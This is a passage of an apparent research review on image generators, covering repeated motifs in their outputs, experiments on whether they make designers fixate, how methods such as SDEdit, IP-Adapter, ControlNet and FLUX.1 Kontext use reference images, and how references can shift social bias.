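Users must notice that a feature keeps returning before they can ask for it to vary. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for such features automatically. It generates ten pictures from the user's prompt with the open model FLUX.1-dev, then searches for the words whose CLIP vector best matches the pictures as a set. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", the search returned "considering experienced beard apostle writing". These words reflect a repeated motif in the pictures, a bearded old man with a manuscript.

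GPT-4o, a language model, then writes new prompts that vary those features, such as one with a young Egyptian woman or a male sculptor. To select among them, POET generates a picture I from each new prompt t and calculates

score = sim(t₀, I) − sim(t₁, I) + 0.1 · sim(t, t₀)

where t₀ is the user's prompt, t₁ contains the words that describe the repeated features, and sim is similarity according to CLIP. A picture scores well if it matches what the user asked for but lacks the features that the first ten pictures shared. The last term favours new prompts that stay close to the original.

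Han and colleagues tested POET on 1,000 picture captions and measured the average difference between pictures from the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.24 for FLUX.1-dev alone, 0.41 when the language model expanded the prompt without information about the repeated features, and 0.48 for the full method. Expanding the prompt therefore produced most of the gain, and searching for shared features added the rest.

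In a study of 28 people recruited from US college campuses, participants rated pairs of POET's pictures as more different than pairs from FLUX.1-dev, by about 1.9 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the task. When participants wrote their own prompts, their satisfaction was 0.6 points higher with POET's pictures. They also needed 0.86 fewer rounds of prompting on average, but this difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. They needed 1.35 fewer rounds with a version of POET that learned from each person's ratings than with a personalised version of FLUX.1-dev, and that difference was significant.

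These results probably favour POET because some tasks called for variety. One starting prompt was for "a range of users" with coffee machines, and another was for a poster to attract "a variety of visitors". A designer with a specific picture in mind might dislike POET's additions as much as those of any other prompt rewriter. Some participants also complained about pictures that looked unrealistic.

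Participants sometimes narrowed the results themselves. One chose a male-looking superhero because she thought a familiar type would appeal to more people. Others wanted something new but couldn't get the model to leave out the usual features. One wrote "Do not just use superman as an example character" and got figures that looked overwhelmingly like Superman, probably because the name in the prompt had more effect than the instruction to avoid him.

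## Whether image generators make designers fixate

Repetition in a model's pictures matters to a designer mainly if it carries over into the designer's own work. Most researchers test for this using the method of David Jansson and Steven Smith, who in 1991 published experiments on design fixation, or "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts".

### Copying a flawed example

Jansson and Smith gave people problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, or a disposable coffee cup that doesn't spill. Half received only the written problem. The others also saw a picture of a possible solution with deliberate flaws, such as a feature that contradicted the brief. Copied flaws are better evidence of fixation than copied good features, because copying a good feature can be sensible but nobody has a reason to copy a flaw.

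The researchers then counted how often the example's features appeared in each group's designs. The group that didn't see the example provides a baseline for how often people think of a feature on their own. If, hypothetically, a feature appeared in 20 percent of that group's designs and 60 percent of the other group's, the example would account for the extra 40 points.

According to the summary in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), the two groups produced similar numbers of designs, but people who had seen the example produced designs that were more like it. They copied its flaws too, even when they were told to avoid particular features. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that the effect appeared with four different design problems and among experienced designers.

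Counting copied features shows that people copy, but doesn't explain why. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) attributes the copying to memory. In its account, seeing an example makes its surface features easier to recall, so they come to mind more often when the designer looks for ideas. Designers can fixate in this way without being attached to the example.

Following an example also has benefits. In some online design contests, entrants can see the leading submissions. *Innovating with Generative AI* cites several studies in which these contests produced designs that were better on average but much less original than those from contests that hid the entries.

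### Detailed pictures and other influences

People tend to copy more from complete, detailed examples than from partial or abstract ones. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Cheng, Mugge and Schoormans in which designers fixated less when they saw only parts of photographs. Taking a break can also help, perhaps because people forget the example's details and remember it more abstractly. Effort can make fixation worse. Viswanathan and Linsey found more fixation among engineers who built physical models of their ideas, and suggested that people find it harder to abandon something they have worked on. Studies have found mixed results on whether warning people helps.

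These results give some reason to worry about image generators. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* points out that the examples in the 1991 experiments were rough sketches, while current tools produce photorealistic pictures. For this reason, the design tool in *Inkspire* (2025) shows generated pictures in a less finished form. But a generator can also produce many different pictures quickly, which might draw a designer away from a first idea.

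### The chatbot avatar experiment

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested the effect on designers in May 2023. They asked 60 university students to sketch an avatar for a chatbot that was "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent". The students had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in industry. They had 20 minutes to draw as many different ideas as they could on paper.

The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three conditions: no aid, Google's image search, or Midjourney 4, then the default version. Everyone saw an example avatar, a friendly robot that the researchers had drawn with 14 distinct features, such as arms and legs.

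Two raters who didn't know the aims of the experiment counted the example's features in each sketch. They also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 clusters of similar designs. The researchers used the number of sketches per person as one measure and calculated three others:

fixation = features shared with the example / 14

variety = (clusters that contain the person's sketches − 1) / (83 − 1)

originality = 1 − (other people with a sketch in the same cluster / all other people)

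A sketch with 7 of the 14 features has a fixation score of 0.5. If 6 of the 59 other participants also drew something in its cluster, its originality is 1 − 6/59, or about 0.90.

The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which give a probability that an effect goes in a particular direction. The table compares the results for each tool with the results for no aid.

| Measure | Image search: effect | Probability that it made things worse | Midjourney: effect | Probability that it made things worse |
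|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation on the example | +0.27 | 98% | +0.32 | over 99% |
| Number of sketches | −0.49 | 98% | −0.21 | 76% |
| Variety | −0.39 | about 92% | −0.29 | 86% |
| Originality | −0.01 | about 80% | −0.03 | 97% |

The effects are on different scales. For fixation, a typical sketch shared about 3.3 of the example's 14 features when people had no aid, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. An effect of −0.21 on the number of sketches is a reduction of a little under a fifth. Originality scores run from 0 to 1, so a reduction of 0.03 is small, and the researchers call the effects on originality negligible.

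The evidence that Midjourney increased copying from the example is strong, but the evidence that it reduced the number and variety of ideas is much weaker. The 20 people who used it drew 92 sketches, almost exactly a third of the total. They drew fewer than the group with no aid partly because they spent time writing prompts and waiting for pictures. The reduction disappeared when the researchers adjusted for time spent sketching.

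The experiment also doesn't show that Midjourney is worse than image search. The difference in fixation between them is about 0.3 features per sketch, which is well within the uncertainty. Image search had the larger negative effect on both the number and the variety of sketches. But the paper concludes that Midjourney lowered fluency (the number of ideas) and variety compared with both image search and no aid, and *Inkspire* repeats that claim.

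### What participants typed and what they drew

Many participants started from the brief or the example when they wrote their prompts. The 117 prompts averaged 3.5 words; 44 percent contained a word from the brief, and 57 percent contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". One participant began with "kind loving caring robot". Of the 468 pictures Midjourney returned, 44 percent showed humanoid robots similar to the example.

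Sketches tended to resemble the generated pictures that came just before them. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave the pictures fixation scores too, and these correlated at 0.56 with the scores of the sketches that followed. One participant said in an interview, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit". But the correlation alone doesn't prove copying. Somebody who already wants to draw a robot will probably ask for a robot and then draw one, whatever Midjourney returns.

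Some people moved away from the example but fixated on Midjourney's pictures instead. One typed "goddess", got pictures of women and drew three similar women's faces. These sketches had low fixation scores because they shared few features with the example robot, although they closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. The researchers call this "fixation displacement". The score can't detect it, so it may understate how much people copied from Midjourney.

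Other participants explored more widely. One began with "dragon", later tried a robot based on Einstein, and ended with an abstract design that had nothing in common with the example.

### From a model's default to a designer's drawing

The fixation score in this experiment measures adherence to the example robot that the researchers drew, not to Midjourney's defaults. Midjourney never received the example, and its pictures resembled it mainly because so many people asked for a robot or a chatbot.

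Midjourney's default may still have contributed, because its default robot may have arms, legs and a friendly face, like the one in the example. But the researchers didn't compare Midjourney with a generator that draws more varied robots, so they couldn't separate the effect of a default from that of the participants' prompts.

Several things have to happen before a biased model produces a fixated designer, and the evidence for them is uneven:

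| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The designer's prompt leaves an attribute open | Direct: prompts in the avatar experiment averaged 3.5 words |
| The model fills the gap with its default | Direct, but mostly from tests without designers |
| The designer copies what the picture shows | Strong for other kinds of example; for generated pictures, mainly correlations and individual cases |
| The designer copies the default attribute in particular | No direct test |
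| The copied default makes the designer's ideas less varied | No direct test |
| The default survives revision and appears in the finished design | No direct test |

*The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type* (Ge and Hou, 2025) comes closer to measuring copying from generated pictures. Ge and Hou asked 84 design students for ideas for an exhibition of the Terracotta Warriors. Eight judges scored, from 1 to 7, how much the students' sketches repeated the AI pictures they had used. Students who generated pictures from text with ChatGPT-4o averaged 3.84, around the middle of the scale. Ge and Hou didn't include a group without AI or check whether the repeated features were ones the model draws by default.

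Researchers could test the missing link between the generator's default and designers' work by changing only the default. For the chef poster, one group of designers would see generated pictures of only men, a second would see equally polished pictures of men and women, and a third would see no pictures. If the first group drew more male chefs than both of the others, the default would have affected their work. The third group is essential because designers have their own stereotypes, and many might draw a man anyway.

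The designers in the chair study by Chen and colleagues often noticed that Midjourney was repeating itself. Noticing this may not be enough to prevent fixation, since participants in the 1991 experiments copied flaws they had been explicitly told to avoid.

### Advertisements made with and without DALL-E 3

Other experiments have given more favourable results. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to design social media advertisements for a university research group. Most were under 30 and came from a college community, and all had done some graphic design. Each person worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3 to make pictures, and for 25 minutes without AI. Half used ChatGPT first. Without AI, people used software such as Photoshop, Figma or Canva and could search for stock pictures.

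This produced 105 usable advertisements. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all of them, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each. None of the raters knew which advertisements involved AI.

Both the clients and the volunteers found the AI-supported advertisements more creative and also weirder. An earlier version of the paper, Fu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, gives the clients' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Creativity was 3.91 with AI and 3.46 without, and weirdness was 4.26 and 3.46. (The earlier version names the model as DALL-E 2.)

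The AI-supported advertisements didn't seem any more useful than the others. Clients predicted how well each one would perform, and volunteers said whether they would click on it. The difference was close to zero on both measures. Clients praised the bright colours of the AI-supported designs but complained that some were too busy or had illegible text. When the designers had to choose their best design, 17 of the 36 picked one made with AI.

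Fu and colleagues also tested participants' creative thinking after each session, for example by asking for unusual uses of an everyday object. Across all participants, working with AI made no significant difference. Those who had never designed with generative AI thought of more uses after the AI session (14.3 compared with 12.5). But they were only a third of the participants, and the researchers looked at several subgroups, so the result could be due to chance.

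None of these measures captures fixation. The researchers didn't count features copied from an example or compare the advertisements with one another. A set of advertisements could get good ratings for creativity even if many of them shared the same robots and bright colours, especially from volunteers who saw only ten.

One client's comments in Fu and colleagues' study bear more directly on stereotypes. The client liked the "representation of diverse teens" in the AI-supported designs but criticised some of the designs made without a generator for overusing stock pictures of white human hands with white robot hands. OpenAI had tuned DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting to make the people in its images more diverse, which may explain the difference. This is one person's impression, but it shows that designers who work without a generator can also pick up clichés from the pictures they find.

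### Ideas and finished posters

Hou, Wang and colleagues, in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, tested whether the effect depends on when a designer uses the generator. They divided the work into an ideation stage, in which people sketched rough concepts, and an implementation stage, in which people turned one into a finished design. They randomly assigned people to use a generator in the first stage, the second, both or neither.

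In the first experiment, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county in China. The researchers treated the 84 design students among them as experts. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.1. Three design professionals who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the work from 1 to 7.

During ideation, the generator helped design students and other students about equally. It raised concept novelty by 1.3 points for people who had it only in this stage and by 0.8 for people who had it in both stages. Design students tried 2.9 ideas on average with the generator and 1.9 without it, while the other students tried 2.3 and 1.6. Ideation also took 4 to 8 minutes longer with the generator.

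During implementation, the generator still helped students who weren't studying design. Those who used it only in this stage gained 0.6 points more in novelty between concept and finished poster than those who worked without it. Design students showed no significant gain, and they took 57 percent longer than design students who worked without AI.

The second experiment, in which 120 working designers made an advertisement for a local farm product, had similar results. Using Midjourney 6.1 for ideation raised novelty by about 2.7 points, and designers tried 3.7 ideas on average instead of 1.9. Using it only for implementation added nearly 15 minutes without significantly improving the ratings.

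*Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) also reports that generated pictures helped most with ideation and made less difference during development.

The large gain during ideation is probably partly due to how finished the generated pictures look. The judges rated complexity as well as novelty and relevance, and a generated picture looks more complete than a rough ten-minute sketch. In the second experiment, designers who had used Midjourney for ideation improved their work less in the next stage, by about 1.1 points of novelty. They were still ahead at the end, but by less than the early ratings suggested.

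Hou, Wang and colleagues found that people tried more ideas with the generator, and conclude that it reduced fixation during ideation. This is reasonable evidence that people were less attached to a single idea, but weaker evidence that they explored more widely, because a generator can easily produce several versions of the same thing and the researchers didn't measure how different the ideas were.

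Hou, Wang and colleagues attribute the delay during implementation to "expertise fixation", a different idea from the one in the avatar experiment. It means sticking to a familiar method when a better one is available. In chess studies, for example, strong players often chose a well-known five-move solution and overlooked a shorter one. The researchers argue that experienced designers had trouble fitting the generator into their usual way of working.

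Their main evidence is that designers made more revisions when they used the generator for implementation. In the second experiment, designers made an average of 16.3 changes with Midjourney and 13.0 without it. They also reported that the work differed more from their normal routine. But changing a picture a lot is nearly the opposite of fixating on it, and designers might make extra changes simply because the generated picture has mistakes.

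### A similar experiment with wooden toys

*GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education* (Xia, Qi and Jin, 2026) used the same three conditions as the avatar experiment, but with Pinterest instead of Google. Forty-five industrial design students each had 160 minutes, eight times as long as in the avatar experiment, to design a wooden toy for training older people's memory and thinking. Each student submitted one annotated sketch, and ten experts rated the sketches without knowing which tool the students had used.

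Students who designed toys with Midjourney got the highest ratings for originality but the lowest for usability and feasibility. Students who used Pinterest got the highest ratings on those last two measures. Both groups did better on originality than students with no tool, whose toys mostly resembled ordinary commercial ones.

The students' working records are less favourable to Midjourney. Xia and colleagues observed that students who used it tried few prompts and often relied on a single picture, which made them settle on a direction early. These students also copied less literally than the Pinterest group. A student may commit to the first interesting picture and still turn it into something unusual.

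This is a useful comparison but not a replication, because Xia and colleagues didn't supply an example or count copied features. They also don't name the version of Midjourney. The lead researcher of the avatar experiment has published a follow-up with nine students, *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026), but it compares ways of giving instructions to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model. Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with a model from 2026.

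### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In the avatar experiment, a sketch's fixation score got worse with each feature it shared with one particular robot. In the later experiments, judges gave their opinion of each design, and a design can seem original to them even if its maker copied most of it from a generated picture. In Ge and Hou's study, for example, students who generated pictures from text repeated more from them than students who used a different AI tool did, but judges rated the first group's ideas as more original.

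The tasks differed too. People in the avatar experiment had to draw everything by hand, so using Midjourney left them less time to sketch. In the advertisement study, participants could put the generated picture straight into their design. This saved them some of the drawing, which clearly helps when the goal is one attractive advertisement rather than many ideas.

The stage of the work explains less of the difference than it seems to, because the avatar experiment was entirely about ideation, the stage where Hou, Wang and colleagues found the largest benefits. Expertise doesn't explain the difference either, because it matters mainly for implementation. In their first experiment, design students and others benefited about equally during ideation.

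The model's age is also an incomplete explanation. Midjourney 4 is more than three years old, and it was slow, which probably left participants with less time. But Hou, Wang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.1, which is even older, helped with ideation.

Using both kinds of measure on the same designs would help. Hou, Wang and colleagues showed all their students example ideas for posters before the first experiment, so they could still count how many features of those examples appear in the students' posters. If students who used the generator copied fewer features, the claim that it reduces fixation would be much stronger.

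A current model could cause more or less fixation than Midjourney 4. Faster generation would leave more time for sketching, and better prompt following would make it easier to get something other than a friendly robot. But more polished pictures may be harder to depart from. Some recent models, such as GPT Image 2, also tend to repeat the same motifs, so a designer who types two or three words from the brief may see fewer alternatives than the participants did in 2023.

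## How a reference image enters the model

A reference image controls different things depending on how the program uses it. The program can start from a noisy copy of the picture, add a compact summary of it to the prompt, follow only its outlines or depth, or pass the whole picture to the network alongside the text. Most current systems pass the whole picture, but people still use the older methods with open models.

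### Starting from a noisy copy

Ordinary generation begins with pure noise. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, began partway through instead. They added noise to a supplied picture and had the model remove it again. The noisy copy is

x(t) = α(t)·x(0) + σ(t)·z

where x(0) is the supplied picture, z is random noise, and α(t) and σ(t) determine how much of each the copy contains. Time runs from 0 for the untouched picture to 1 for noise, the opposite direction from the Qwen-Image formula.

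The user chooses the starting time, which many image programs call the strength. For a flow model, the starting point is

start = (1 − strength) × picture + strength × noise

At a strength of 0.6, the starting point is 40 percent picture and 60 percent noise. In a run of 28 steps, the program skips roughly the first 11 and carries out the other 17. At a strength of 0 the program returns the picture unchanged, and at 1 it doesn't use the picture at all.

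Meng and colleagues tested this with rough colour strokes as guides for pictures of rooms. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the strokes. Starting times between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides, while an all-white guide needed more noise. These starting times don't transfer directly to other models, because α and σ vary by model.

Noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes and areas of colour. At a moderate strength, the model therefore keeps the picture's layout and main colours but redraws textures and small features. This fits the finding by Yamamoto and colleagues that layout takes shape early. A small face in the background can keep its position but lose the features that identify the person.

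The method is awkward for adding something new. An empty chair will probably stay empty at a low strength, and a strength high enough to add a person may also change the chair. A mask can keep chosen areas exactly as they were.

### Adding the picture through attention

A picture can also reach the network the way a prompt does in Stable Diffusion, through attention. Each position in the emerging picture produces a query, and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value. All three are vectors. With the queries, keys and values collected in the tables Q, K and V, the calculation is

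Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from getting too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. If the weights at one position are 0.7 for "nurse" and 0.3 for "chair", the output there is 0.7 times the value for "nurse" plus 0.3 times the value for "chair".

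Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, added a second attention calculation for the reference image. CLIP's image encoder first reduces the reference to a single vector. A small network turns that into four vectors of the same size as the ones for the prompt's tokens, and new layers compute keys K′ and values V′ from them. The queries stay the same, and the program adds the two results:

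Attention(Q, K, V) + s · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

The number s (λ in the paper) sets the weight of the reference image. At s = 0, the model behaves as if it had no reference. Raising s gives the reference more influence, but the prompt still affects the output because the text term keeps its full weight.

Guidance affects the reference image as well as the prompt. In IP-Adapter, it compares a prediction that uses both with one that uses neither, so it exaggerates whatever either one makes more likely.

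IP-Adapter passes on the general content and style of a reference image. Ye and colleagues state that it can't reproduce a specific subject exactly, which is unsurprising because it represents a whole photograph with four vectors. In a test with 5,000 photographs, the average CLIP similarity between the reference and the generated pictures was 0.828, compared with 0.736 for the best earlier adapter and 0.858 for the best model trained from scratch for this purpose. Since the adapter and the test both rely on CLIP, the score probably misses details that CLIP overlooks.

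A version with 16 vectors, taken from a grid of image features, matched the reference images more closely. It also copied their spatial arrangement, which can make the results less varied.

### Fixing the layout

Sometimes a designer wants to keep only the composition of a picture. A program can extract a map of its edges, its depth or the pose of a person in it, or the designer can draw a sketch. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which makes the model follow the map or sketch.

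ControlNet leaves the original network unchanged and trains a copy of part of it. For one block of layers F, with input x and an encoded map c, the output is

y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

F′ is the trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights all start at zero, so at first y = F(x) and the model's output is unchanged. As training moves these weights away from zero, the map begins to affect the picture.

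An edge map contains no colours or materials, and a pose skeleton doesn't show a person's skin tone, age or clothes. If a user supplies a skeleton with the prompt "chef in kitchen", one of the examples from Zhang and colleagues, the skeleton sets the chef's pose, but the model still determines the rest of the chef's appearance, including skin tone and age.

The model also infers what the shapes represent. During training, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the prompts with empty text, which made the network better at recognising content from the map alone. When a user supplies ambiguous shapes and a prompt that names no object, the model turns the shapes into something plausible given its training.

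A layout reference can control more of the image than the designer intended. *Skip-and-Play* (2024) used depth maps to fix the pose of an object. Even when ControlNet was active for only the first 40 percent of the steps, the generated object took on the original's shape as well as its pose. A designer who wants a different chair at the same angle may therefore get one with the same shape and only a new surface.

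A reference image can also determine less of the output. Zhang and colleagues generated scenes from maps that label each region, such as wall or floor, then ran a segmentation program on the results to recover the regions. The overlap with the original maps averaged 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The same program averaged 0.58 on the real photographs, so its own mistakes explain only part of the mismatch.

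### Passing the picture's tokens to the network

FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model from Black Forest Labs, receives the reference as part of its input. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe the goal as learning

p(x | y, c)

which is the probability of a picture x given a reference y and an instruction c. When there is no reference, the program leaves out y, and the same network can generate pictures from text alone.

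An autoencoder first compresses the reference into tokens, each representing a small patch. The program places these after the tokens of the picture it is generating. Attention works over the whole sequence, so any patch of the new picture can draw on any patch of the reference and on the instruction. Every token also has a position. A patch of the new picture at height h and width w has position (0, h, w), and the patch in the same place in the reference has position (1, h, w). The first number distinguishes the two pictures, and the other two preserve their layouts.

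Training works as in other flow models, except that the network also receives y. Only the new picture contains noise, so the reference stays clean at every step, whereas in SDEdit the noise destroys some of it at the start. The model can therefore copy fine details from the reference while moving the object, changing the viewpoint or adding a person.

Qwen-Image's editing version encodes the reference image twice, according to *Qwen-Image Technical Report*. An autoencoder converts the image into tokens that preserve its appearance. A vision-language model processes the image and the user's text, with a fixed instruction to describe the image's key features and then explain how the text should change them. The image network receives the vision-language model's internal vectors, not a written description. The Qwen Team found that these vectors helped the editing model follow instructions and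 that the autoencoder's tokens helped it stay faithful to the reference image.

Its successor, Qwen-Image-2.0, replaces the vision-language model's vectors for the image with the compressed picture but keeps the vectors for the text (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*). It also has a prompt rewriter for editing instructions, trained to preserve the instruction and take the supplied picture into account, so it should add less than a rewriter for short text prompts.

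Even with access to the reference, a model may use it more or less. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) found that attention to the source picture falls during generation for some edits. When they switched three editing models to plain text-to-image generation for part of the process, the edits improved and, on average, stayed about as close to the source as before. The models evidently draw on their text-to-image training when they edit. Their defaults also come from that training, although this experiment didn't measure bias.

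### Which method current systems use

Passing the reference image's tokens to the network has become the usual method for new general-purpose models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, compared ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026 and found that training one model for both generation and editing is now standard. Seedream 4.0, Qwen-Image, JoyAI-Image and FireRed join the reference's compressed tokens to those of the new picture. HunyuanImage 3.0 places the reference's tokens before those of the new picture. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes the same trend and presents a small model that handles text prompts, single pictures and several pictures at once.

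One exception is *VIBE* (2026), which stacks the source picture on top of the noisy one as extra channels, like extra colour layers, because this takes less computation. Black Forest Labs tried stacking in early experiments for FLUX.1 Kontext and got worse results.

Less is known about closed systems, and Wu and colleagues call their account of them speculative. A designer using GPT Image or Nano Banana can upload a reference image but usually can't tell how the system processes it, and has no setting like s to adjust.

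### Settled, open and shifted attributes

Whatever the method, each attribute of the new picture is settled, open or shifted. It is settled if nearly every output copies it from the reference. It is open if the reference doesn't change how often the model draws each version of it, and shifted if the reference changes those frequencies without showing the attribute.

The distribution p(x | y, c) makes this easier to test. Keep the instruction c the same, change the reference y, and count the results. Suppose a designer generates 100 pictures of a nurse in a plain wooden chair, and 95 of the nurses are women. If the count is also about 95 with a leather executive chair, the nurse's gender is open, and the model has a strong default. If it drops to 70, the chair has shifted the gender, although neither photograph contained a person. (These numbers are invented.)

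Changing the reference image is a fairer test than removing it, because generating an image from text alone is a different task from editing one. The model may have learned the two tasks from different data, so the results could differ for reasons unrelated to the chair.

Most designers would want some shifts, such as a hospital ward becoming more likely when the reference image shows a hospital chair. A shift is more worrying when it follows a stereotype, for example if an image of an expensive chair led the model to draw the nurse as a white man.

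How much a reference image determines an attribute depends on the method and its settings. The photograph mostly determines the chair's colour when FLUX.1 Kontext receives it, but if ControlNet receives only the photograph's edges, they don't specify the colour. Lowering s in IP-Adapter or raising the strength in SDEdit weakens the reference's influence on every attribute it shows.

### A nurse in a supplied chair

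Suppose the designer uploads a photograph of a green armchair to a current editing model and types "a nurse sitting in this chair". The words "this chair" indicate what the model should keep. If the edit works, the chair's shape, colour and fabric come from the photograph.

Neither the photograph nor the prompt gives the nurse's gender, age, skin tone or build, so the model has to fill them in, using the same network that draws nurses from text alone. Black Forest Labs began training FLUX.1 Kontext from a finished text-to-image model. For Qwen-Image-2.0, text-to-image examples made up 90 percent of the data in the first stage of training and 70 percent later. There is little reason to expect a different default nurse just because the chair came from a photograph. In the 2022 tests by Bianchi and colleagues, the default nurse was a woman.

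Nobody appears to have run this exact test, but there is evidence that biases survive editing. In *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to edit synthetic pictures and found social biases involving combinations of attributes such as gender and race.

If the reference image shows the chair against a white background, it also leaves the room unspecified. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models with text prompts about subjects such as food, clothing and buildings. When the prompts named no country, the pictures most resembled those generated for the United States. A nurse added to a plain photograph may therefore end up in an American-looking clinic.

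Other references settle different things:

| Reference | Mostly settled | Left open | Possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the chair | The chair's shape, colour and fabric | The nurse's appearance, the room | An expensive chair changes who sits in it |
| Portrait of a person | The face, hair and skin tone | The uniform, pose, chair and workplace | The person's apparent age changes their role |
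| Sketch of a seated figure | The pose, outlines and composition | The colours, materials, skin tone and age | A skirt or long hair in outline makes a woman more likely |
| Old poster, for its style | The palette, texture and drawing technique | The nurse, the chair and the composition | The period brings back a white cap and a female nurse |

The shifts in the table are predictions from how the models learn, not measured results.

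A portrait fills the largest gap, because the designer has chosen what the nurse looks like. This works only to the extent that the model preserves the face. IP-Adapter may produce somebody who only looks similar, and editing models sometimes change a person's apparent race, skin tone, gender or age when the instructions don't call for it, which is called identity drift. The portrait also doesn't specify the workplace, so a model could still put the nurse at a bedside more often than in a manager's office.

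A stick-figure sketch specifies the pose but almost nothing about the person. A more detailed sketch contains hints about hair, clothes and build, which the model may treat as evidence of gender even if the designer drew them without thinking.

A style reference is the easiest kind to misjudge, because particular styles and subjects appear together in the training pictures. A designer may want only the flat colours of a 1950s poster, but most nurses in such posters were probably women in white caps. The designer can describe the nurse they want in words, though Dai and colleagues found that models often fail to follow such requests when the default is strong.

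Designers can also combine references, such as a portrait, a chair and a colour palette. *MultiRef* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such combinations using ten kinds of reference. It didn't combine depth maps, edges and sketches with one another, because all three describe the picture's overall structure, but it allowed a style reference with any of them. The best model, OmniGen, averaged 66.6 percent of the ideal result on artificial examples and 79.0 percent on requests taken from a Photoshop forum. Some models followed the style of one picture but ignored the subject of another, so supplying a reference doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. The models tested are older than the current editors.

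### Associations in the encoder and the adapter

The parts of the model that process a reference image were also trained on data, much of it from the web, so using a reference can add associations from that data.

Girrbach and colleagues explain that CLIP's training makes the vector for a picture similar to the vector for its caption and different from those for other captions. A photograph of a chair therefore gets a vector close to the vectors for the words people use with similar photographs. If captions for leather desk chairs often mention bosses and captions for rocking chairs often mention grandmothers, the vectors for pictures of those chairs can reflect some of these associations.

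Tests have found social biases in CLIP's image encoder. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports that the encoder tends to associate pictures representing careers with men. It also found a strong association between gender and science in the text encoder, but no significant one in the image encoder. Replacing words with a picture can therefore replace one set of associations with another. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) compared pictures of people with pictures of other concepts and found that CLIP associated people who looked Arab-Muslim or African-American with unpleasant things.

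These results matter most for IP-Adapter, which gets all its information about the reference from CLIP's image encoder. However, they describe only the encoder, not the finished pictures. IP-Adapter's version of CLIP, OpenCLIP, may also have stronger or weaker associations.

The adapter also learns from training data. Ye and colleagues trained it on about 10 million captioned pictures from two large web collections, LAION-2B and COYO-700M, and it learned which features of a reference image help to reconstruct a picture. If office chairs in those collections usually appear with men in suits, the adapter can learn to make such men more likely whenever the reference shows an office chair. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't test for social bias.

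Autoencoders probably add fewer associations. Developers train them mainly to compress a picture and restore it accurately, which doesn't require learning, for example, what kind of person usually sits in a chair. The Qwen Team trained the autoencoder of Qwen-Image-2.0 partly to match features that represent meaning, so it may not be entirely neutral. In models like FLUX.1 Kontext, most associations probably arise later, when the main network processes the tokens.

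Swapping one chair for another can therefore reveal a shift but not its cause, which in IP-Adapter could be the encoder, the adapter or the original model. Lowering s would reduce anything the encoder and adapter contribute, but it would also make the chair in the picture look less like the one the designer supplied.

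## How references widen or narrow the range of pictures

A reference image determines some details that the prompt doesn't specify. If the prompt asks for a nurse, portraits of twenty different people can produce twenty different nurses, while one portrait used twenty times produces much the same nurse each time. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly in separate experiments with different models and measures of variety.

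### Retrieving photographs of varied people

*FairRAG* (Shrestha, Zou and colleagues, 2024) automatically finds reference images when a user types a prompt such as "Photo of a doctor". It uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model that is now several generations old.

The system searches 330,777 photographs of people for ones that match the prompt. It adds the words "with any age, gender, skin tone" to the search, takes the 250 closest matches and chooses 20 of them. Each of the 20 photographs then guides one generated picture.

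To choose the 20, the system relies on stored predictions of each person's age group, gender and skin tone. It lists the distinct combinations of these among the 250 photographs and gives each combination the weight

weight = 1 / (a/6 + g/2 + s/10)

where a, g and s count the listed combinations that have its age group, its gender and its skin tone. The numbers 6, 2 and 10 are how many values each attribute can take. Suppose the list has ten combinations. If a combination's age group appears in six of them, its gender in eight and its skin tone in five, its weight is 1/5.5, or about 0.18. If those counts are one, two and one, the weight is about 0.79, so the system is more than four times as likely to choose the rarer combination.

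CLIP's image encoder turns the chosen photograph into a vector, and a small layer turns that vector into an extra token. Shrestha and colleagues trained only this layer and left the image model unchanged. The full prompt is "Photo of a doctor, with age, gender and skin tone of:" followed by the token, with no age or skin tone written out. A picture took 3 seconds to generate instead of 2.8.

They measured output diversity with normalised entropy:

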